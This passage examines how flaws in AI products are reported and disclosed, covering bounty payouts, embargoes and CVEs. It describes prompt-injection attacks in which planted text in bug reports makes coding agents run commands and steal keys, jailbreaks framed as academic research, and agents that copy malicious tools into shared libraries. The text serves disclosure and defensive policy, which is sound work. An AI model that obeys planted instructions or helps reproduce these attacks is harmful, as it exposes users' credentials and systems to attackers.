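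A company has good reason to keep a campaign on biological risks private, because a working jailbreak could help somebody make a weapon and a defense may take weeks to build. Choosing the participants also lets the company check who they are before encouraging them to seek dangerous answers. GitHub gives more ordinary reasons for its invitation-only program: faster replies, higher pay and closer work with researchers who have already sent good reports.

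Bug bounty participants who have to sign a confidentiality agreement may be unable to publish their success rate, describe a failed defense, or even confirm that they took part. Customers and everyone else outside the program then learn only what the company chooses to release. A researcher who wants to write a paper should read the agreement before running the first test, and ask whether it covers failed attacks and whether it ever expires. An agreement that withholds the attack text but allows summary results after a fixed delay would protect the public from most of the danger while hindering science much less.

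### Reports written by machines

Language models have made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. If a company needs an hour to check each report and 20 out of 100 are valid, it spends five hours for each valid report. If machine-written reports raise the total to 500 and the valid ones to 25, it spends 20 hours for each valid report.

Reports about AI products take especially long to check, because a reviewer may need dozens of attempts to reproduce a failure. The people who submit them can also easily make honest mistakes. For example, a chatbot that seems to reveal its secret instructions may have invented them.

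GitHub responded by asking for stronger proof and paying less for unproven researchers' work. It accepts reports that researchers prepared with AI, as long as a person has reproduced the flaw and can demonstrate its impact. In July 2026 it restructured the payments. GitHub (2026) set these rates for reports made on or after July 27:

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
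| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public program previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers can qualify for the VIP tier's higher rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Those without enough of a track record on HackerOne, which hosts the program, can make up to four submissions to establish one. This limit is fair to a newcomer with one solid finding, but it suits an academic team less well if the team has twelve related injections to report and no history on the platform. Such a team should combine them into a single report.

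Google went further with its bounty for open-source software and, from October 1, 2026, stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself. It blamed a surge in automated reports, most of them invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had first tried milder measures, demanding stronger proof of some flaws in March and ending rewards for lower-priority projects in April (Rudra, 2026, *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*). Google still pays for flaws in how it builds and distributes the software, and it has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

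Researchers can still report flaws in AI products during the freeze. Poireault (2026) notes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google sends flaws closely tied to its AI products to a separate AI program. SecurityWeek reported that Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties overall in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, although individual rewards might fall.

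OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards in November 2026. The midpoint of its payment range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI had already raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported.

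The increase applies to OpenAI's security program, not its Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI can move reports between the two, so whether it classifies an injection as a security flaw or a safety problem may determine whether the researcher can earn $30,000 or $7,500. A researcher who can show that the injection crossed an access boundary, for instance by reaching another customer's data, should focus the report on that.

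GitHub's cuts and OpenAI's increases both move money toward researchers with a record of good work. OpenAI now multiplies the payment for high-quality reports and has a five-tier loyalty scheme. It also uses its own models to reproduce flaws and test fixes, which may let it handle more reports than a volunteer project could. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings as automated tools make them easier to find. She said in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that the number of programs covering AI had doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI flaws had risen 222%. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so it benefits if this business grows, but the figures do suggest that real AI flaws are still reaching released products.

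### Six tests of a mature program

An open reporting channel, a clear scope, legal protection, response times, a severity scale and a public record of fixes matter more to a researcher or customer than a bounty's top prize, which is a poor measure of how well the program works.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and 0DIN all have a reporting channel open to the public. But OpenAI's private campaigns are not public, so a researcher with an unusual jailbreak may have to wait for the next campaign or go elsewhere.

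Google and 0DIN also have a clear scope, because they name the products covered and the effects they will pay for. Piao and colleagues put Anthropic in the group with the most detailed AI guidance in 2025. OpenAI's scope is clear for injections, where a researcher can measure the 50% threshold, but "plausible and material harm" leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment.

Google explains how it assesses the severity of an abuse problem by its impact and probability, and 0DIN bases its prices on whether a flaw allows reading, writing or running commands. OpenAI's announcement of its safety program gives no severity scale, though its security program distinguishes medium, high and critical flaws. Microsoft, whose policy Piao and colleagues also studied, has a separate severity table for AI systems.

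Legal protection is weaker. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI had some kind of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others, but a safe harbor may cover only conventional hacking. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all fell short in the 2024 comparison of safe harbors. They could largely meet this test by adopting HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research and listing their agents as in scope. 0DIN can't meet it for products that Mozilla doesn't own.

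Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to commit to a response time (65%, compared with 31% of other policies). Some companies promised an answer within 90 days, while others promised one "as soon as possible", which a researcher can't hold them to. OpenAI's announcement and 0DIN's scope page set no deadline. Publishing how long its last hundred reports took would be better evidence of a company's response time than any promise.

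A public record of fixes is the hardest test to meet, because companies can pay a bounty without publishing an advisory. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025, but customers can't learn from that total which flaws existed or whether Google fixed them. Cursor failed the test of scope because its policy didn't mention AI. But it published an advisory about the injection that let attackers run code, so its customers could find out that they had been at risk.

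## Telling the vendor, other vendors and the public

A researcher who has shown that a shopping agent will forward its user's mail has to decide whom to tell and when. In private disclosure, the researcher tells only the vendor, which decides whether anyone else hears about the flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. In immediate public disclosure, the vendor, its customers and any attackers find out on the same day.

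Coordinated disclosure is the norm in computer security. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) recommends contacting vendors 60 to 90 days before publication. Going public immediately makes more sense when there is nobody to coordinate with, for example because the manufacturer has closed. Even then, the researcher can first tell a computer emergency response team, an organization that handles such reports.

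### Embargoes and CVEs in ordinary software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in version 2.3 of a mail program that companies install on their own machines. The researcher reports it to the vendor and agrees to an embargo, a period of 90 days in which the researcher publishes nothing. The vendor writes version 2.4 and registers the flaw in the public CVE catalog. When 2.4 comes out, the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice that names the affected versions and the fix, and the researcher publishes the details. Many companies run scanners that compare their installed software with the catalog. These scanners flag version 2.3, and administrators install 2.4.

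The embargo protects customers until there is a fix, and the CVE and the advisory then protect those who haven't installed it yet. Both have to reach customers quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report from the security firm Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure.

AI may shorten the time further. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes embargoes less effective for open-source projects. A project that develops in public may reveal a fix before most users can install it, and an agent can work backward from the fix to the flaw. Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster.

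### Why AI products fit this routine badly

Unlike the mail program, an AI product may have more than one vendor, its flaw may have no definite fix, and its customers may be unable to choose when to install a new version.

A shopping agent can combine one company's model with another's harness and a third's filter, and each company can reasonably think that another should act. The same injection may also work on competitors' products. If it does, a vendor that announces a fix to its own agent may be giving attackers a method to use against those products.

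Vendors often fix a flaw only partially. Lent and colleagues point out that a flaw may be part of the model itself, or too expensive to fix by retraining. The vendor can add an instruction or a filter instead, which might lower an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%. It is then unclear whether an embargo that lasts "until the flaw is fixed" has ended.

Disclosure can be useful even without a fix. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a huge set of images for training AI, in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but companies that had already trained models on it couldn't remove the problem by changing a few lines of code. Their options were to retrain or accept the risk, and they couldn't have made that choice without the disclosure.

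Customers of a hosted product usually don't choose when to update, because the vendor changes the product for everyone. But some AI tools run in the customer's own systems, in whatever version the customer selected. A set of reports published in 2026 involved both kinds of product.

### Guan's reports on three coding agents

In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes for security problems. The tool runs in GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs, and reads text written by whoever proposes a change. The same job holds the project's secret keys. Guan showed that planted text could make the tool run commands. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal keys, and that Guan showed it could.

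Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then found the same weakness in Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles bug reports and similar requests, and in GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code to resolve them. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), published on April 15, reports the findings and quotes some of the companies' replies. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives details of Google's change.

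| Company | Payment | Response | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one command and revised the documentation | The tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt | None quoted |
| GitHub | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | A "previously identified architectural limitation" |

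None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, and none replied to Lyons's questions.

Anthropic's explanation has some merit. Its documentation says to use the tool only on trusted changes and recommends that a maintainer approve any job started by an outside contributor. The tool's failure on hostile text therefore doesn't necessarily mean it is broken. Guan also notes that when outsiders propose changes from their own copies of a project, GitHub by default withholds secrets from the jobs those changes trigger, so the attack works only on projects that give such jobs access to those secrets.

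But Anthropic also rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and changed the tool in response, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the tool was working as intended. A warning in the documentation also reaches only people who read it, and someone who had installed the tool before the report had no particular reason to check the documentation again.

GitHub first closed the report, saying the flaw was a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a defense to keep secrets away from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March 2026. An architectural limitation may explain why a full fix takes a long time, but it is a poor reason not to warn customers, who could have kept valuable keys away from the agent in the meantime.

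The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* suggests another explanation, that there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. That can't be the only reason, because Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had published a CVE in January for the injection flaw in Copilot Studio. The Next Web itself also mentions three CVEs for a different Anthropic tool that processes code repositories.

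The changes also left much of the problem in place. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools, and that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different text, though he had not attempted a full bypass. A complete advisory would therefore have covered both updating and removing any tools and keys that the agent didn't need. Customers could have removed those without waiting for a fix.

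### Pinned versions and hosted services

The Anthropic and Google tools run in a project's own automated jobs, and the project can "pin" them to an exact version. Pinning is normally good practice because it stops a malicious or faulty update from getting in unnoticed, but it also keeps out security fixes. Guan told Lyons he was certain that some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version". The Next Web points out that a vulnerability scanner won't flag the old version without a CVE, and a security team has nothing to track without an advisory.

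Attackers may be better informed than these users. Guan's account identifies the exact code change Anthropic made to block the command. Anyone who studies such changes, or has an agent do it, could work out that there had been a flaw and look for projects still running the old version.

The Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own infrastructure, so every customer would get a fix without having to update anything. They would still need to know whether somebody has already used the flaw against them. Guan advises them to check for hidden text in bug reports they have already assigned to Copilot. If they find any, they should replace their keys, because a stolen key can still work after the agent is fixed. GitHub could help by searching its logs and contacting affected customers.

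A CVE would therefore have been most useful to people with pinned versions, while an advisory with dates and signs of an attack would have helped both groups.

### How soon to tell the vendor

USENIX's guidelines for its 2025 security conference expect researchers to report vulnerabilities as soon as they discover them, unless they can show convincingly that waiting serves users or people in general. Delay can expose people to harm, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently and the vendor may need time to respond. Reviewers may reject a paper if the researchers have neither reported the flaw nor justified the delay when they submit it.

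Reporting an attack early can interfere with measuring how often it works on a hosted product. Suppose an injection works in 12 of the first 20 trials, and the researcher wants another 180 for a precise estimate. If the researcher reports it now, the vendor might change the product partway through those trials and spoil the measurement. But the users' interest in an early fix matters more, and the vendor doesn't need a precise rate to start work. The researcher can rerun the attack to rule out a mistake, send the report, record its date, and then continue testing.

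### A 90-day embargo with many vendors

Zendel and colleagues planted reviews that steered agents toward an invented company. They notified the makers of every model they tested, as well as the four browser-agent vendors and the makers of two injection filters. Judging by the products in the study, they notified eleven companies. Each notice started a 90-day embargo, which the team extends for any company still working on a fix.

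The embargo covers the full set of attack reviews and their templates. The paper describes the method and prints one shortened example of each kind of review. A capable attacker could write more from these, so the embargo mainly prevents people from copying a finished set. This still helps, because the team tested the set on many products, and an attacker without it would have to repeat that work.

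The extension rule protects customers of a slow vendor, but it has no stated limit. With eleven companies, the slowest one determines when the full materials come out, because an attack text released for one product may still work on the others. A fixed maximum, with an earlier date for any company that doesn't respond, would give vendors time without letting one postpone publication indefinitely.

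Zendel and colleagues published their defense, the instruction to look for independent support, immediately and in full. Anyone who runs an agent can add it, including businesses the team couldn't have known to notify. Attackers can read it too, and may fake the independent support. Publishing it still seems sensible, because the unprotected agents were much easier to manipulate.

### When the technique is already known

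Owiredu-Ashley, who used one AI model to attack three others, did not notify any vendor. The successful jailbreaks presented harmful requests as academic research, a simulation or routine technical work. Other researchers had already described these approaches, so Owiredu-Ashley concluded that the attacks had revealed no new technical vulnerability.

A vendor can know that academic framing sometimes works without knowing that it works on a particular model for a particular request. Three of the four successful attacks worked on the first message, and all three judges gave those answers the highest score for compliance. These results were specific to models that people were using, and sending them to the vendors would have taken little effort. USENIX's reasoning also depends on whether a flaw exposes people to harm, not on whether the technique is new.

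The paper withholds the successful prompts because their exact wording could help attackers. If so, the vendors could also use it to test their safeguards, which weakens the paper's argument for not telling them.

There are reasons to send one short message instead of four detailed reports, but they don't justify the decision to send nothing. The study's 15 conversations are limited evidence of a persistent weakness. Many vendors don't accept jailbreak reports through their bounty programs, and a company that receives thousands of variations on familiar tricks may learn little from four more.

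### When the flaw is in the design

Some flaws come from the way a whole class of agents is built. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe one in *EVOMAL* that they call "inherent to the paradigm". It affects coding agents that write their own tools by imitating tools from a shared library. If an agent reads a malicious tool, it may copy the harmful code into a new one, save that to the library and run it later. In tests of six models, the agents did this on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. Three of the models stayed infected after the team removed the original malicious tools, because the agents' own copies were still there.

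An embargo on such a flaw may seem pointless because no single vendor owns the design, no patch is coming, and a secret shared with everyone who builds these agents wouldn't stay secret for long. It would also leave the people running the agents unaware of the danger.

But a small change can make a flaw much less dangerous, even if the flaw is inherent to the design. Wu and colleagues wrote an instruction that discourages agents from copying in this way. It reduced the rate to 6.7% or less, with no statistically significant drop in tasks completed. Developers of the most widely used agents could add such an instruction in days, so even a short embargo could protect many people. A flaw in a shared design also puts more people at risk than a flaw in one product, so a head start for defenders is more valuable.

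A reasonable compromise would be to tell the main developers and the operators of the shared libraries, wait a few weeks, and then publish the finding with the defense. For widespread flaws, USENIX similarly recommends considering an organization that coordinates disclosure, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, instead of or in addition to contacting every company directly.

### What researchers report doing

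Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defenses in language technology, published from 2019 to 2024. None stated that its authors had carried out coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics at all. By comparison, more than a fifth of the security papers that Sri Ramulu and colleagues read discussed disclosing vulnerabilities.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in behavior. Many of the 80 papers describe attacks on older models that anyone can download, such as BERT and RoBERTa, or on small models that the authors had trained themselves. Authors who attack their own model have no vendor to tell, and it is less clear what a company should do about an old model that it no longer maintains. Some authors may also have contacted a company without mentioning it in the paper. It is harder to excuse the papers on newer commercial models for not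 stating whether the authors had told the vendor.

The sample has other limits. Lent and colleagues searched one archive for terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", so they may have missed papers that describe their subject as jailbreaks or prompt injection. They estimate that they covered about 35% of the relevant papers at the field's main conferences. They also left out papers that had not been peer reviewed. They give a counterexample from outside the sample, in which researchers reported an attack to OpenAI and waited for its response before publishing.

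*Recognition Without Mitigation* looked at 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Of these, 31 acknowledged that criminals could misuse the agent, but only eight reported a concrete step to reduce that risk, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Nine papers described getting around a model's safeguards to make it attack systems, and none reported telling the model's provider. In three other cases, researchers had contacted providers about dangerous abilities they had seen.

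In these papers, the commercial models were mostly tools rather than the subject of testing. A team that used a familiar trick to stop a model from refusing may not have thought of it as a discovery. Some teams may also have worried about admitting they had broken the provider's terms. Nine is a small number, and the study records only what authors wrote, which may not be everything they did.

The study's choice of papers could also have affected its figures. It found 35 through a database search and 19 by following citations to two early papers, so it may overrepresent work related to those two. One author coded the papers, two AI models coded them again as a check, and both authors reviewed the disagreements.

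Most of the 54 papers predate the rules that security conferences adopted for 2026. Four of the six conferences in the study now require or encourage coordinated disclosure when a paper reports a vulnerability. Later papers will show whether authors report more flaws under these rules.

Lent and colleagues identify a practical obstacle to disclosure that conference rules won't remove. Researchers can run the same attack on 30 models overnight, and reviewers often reward them for doing so. But each company expects its own report, and somebody has to answer its questions, so disclosure takes more work with every vendor.

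### One report for several vendors

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce this work. It recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of engagement for researchers, so that reports are easier to submit, reproduce and sort by urgency. It also recommends that companies run broad disclosure programs with legal protection for researchers, and that shared infrastructure send each report to all the parties it may affect.

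AI providers need a shared system for reporting flaws because jailbreaks and other flaws can transfer between providers. Guan reported the flaw in Anthropic's tool in October 2025, then had to test the other two agents and report separately to Google and GitHub. Anthropic judged the flaw critical, while GitHub initially closed the report on its own product. With a shared system, the October report might have prompted all three companies to check their agents at the same time.

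Some of what Longpre and colleagues asked for now exists, including HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research and the broader scope of OpenAI's safety bounty. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne co-wrote the paper. Mozilla's 0DIN takes reports about many companies' products but chooses which reports to buy. Researchers still seem to have to share reports between vendors themselves, as Guan did with three companies and Zendel and colleagues did with eleven.

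A routing system would have its own difficulties. More recipients mean more chances of a leak, and a vendor may object to a competitor learning about its weaknesses before it has dealt with them. Somebody would have to decide which companies receive a report, and a small developer left off the list would be at a disadvantage. Bounties also discourage sharing. Guan's reports earned $1,937 in total from three companies, but a researcher whose first report went to everybody might be paid only once. Vendors could solve this by agreeing that each affected company will pay separately for a shared report.

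A standard form would help even without shared infrastructure. For the shopping agent, it could record the product, the dates of the tests, the attacker's goal, the number of successes and trials, and the other products on which the same text worked. A researcher could fill it in once and send the relevant parts to each vendor. The reviewers would at least be answering the same questions, and the researcher could later show what each company was told and when.

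### Releasing attack texts

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether to publish the text of an attack. Without the text, other teams can't repeat the experiment exactly, and readers can't easily tell whether a high success rate came from a general weakness or from unusually skillful writing. Defenders also need examples to test their own products.

Lent and colleagues also argue that withholding the details of an attack can slow defenders more than attackers, because determined attackers will rebuild it from the paper's description, while defenders have other work to do and may never get around to it. In their survey, 36% of the papers had no usable public code, either because the authors released none or because the link was broken or led to an empty repository.

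This argument is convincing for professional attackers but less so for everyone else. Someone with a passing interest in stealing keys or getting forbidden instructions might paste in a working text but would never spend a week developing one. Language models make it easier for such people to rebuild an attack, so withholding the text delays them less than it used to, though it can still stop the least motivated.

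Guan's case gives little support to another argument for publication, that it pressures vendors to fix flaws. GitHub reopened his report after he privately sent technical evidence, before he had published anything, and the fixes he described to SecurityWeek after publication were still incomplete. Publication did warn users, which the companies hadn't done.

Guan published enough detail to repeat the attacks and linked to a demonstration. The warning was justified, since people with pinned versions had no other way to find out. The working examples are harder to defend, because old versions were still in use and the underlying weakness remained, so anyone could have tried variations on what he showed. He could have first published the names of the affected tools, the conditions for an attack and a safe configuration, and released the rest later. The vendors already had the proof, and two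 of them had paid for it before GitHub did, so he didn't need to publish it to convince them.

The danger also depends on how the product is updated. Once a vendor fixes a hosted agent, the old text is of little use against it, although it may work on another company's agent. The same text can remain dangerous for years against a tool with pinned versions. Google's finding that few people had reused published data-theft prompts doesn't show what would happen with an attack of this kind.

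The usual compromise is to release the work in stages. The researcher publishes the finding and any defense, gives vendors time to respond, and then makes the full text available to everyone or on request. Zendel and colleagues plan to release their full set after the embargo to people who request it and agree to use it only for research. Owiredu-Ashley offers the withheld prompts to researchers who want to repeat the study.

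How well release on request works depends on who answers the requests. Both papers direct readers to an author, who has to work out whether a stranger is a researcher, a competitor or a criminal. The author may refuse a graduate student without a well-known supervisor and approve a thief with a convincing university email address. Authors also change jobs and stop answering old accounts, so a study that others can repeat today may become impossible to check in five years. Research-use terms can't retrieve the text once a recipient has passed it on.

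Withholding the text of successful prompts can also give a false impression of safety if researchers release something more powerful. Owiredu-Ashley withholds the prompts but lists the model specially trained to write attacks among the materials released with the paper. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and the new model was built to avoid such refusals. Someone who obtained it could generate new prompts without needing the withheld ones.

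A university archive or a conference could hold attack texts more dependably than an individual author. It could publish its criteria for access, record who received what, and set a date for reconsidering each restriction. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so that later readers could check that the authors had supplied the version they tested. The archive's staff would still have to decide who counts as a defender, probably with no more evidence than the authors have now.
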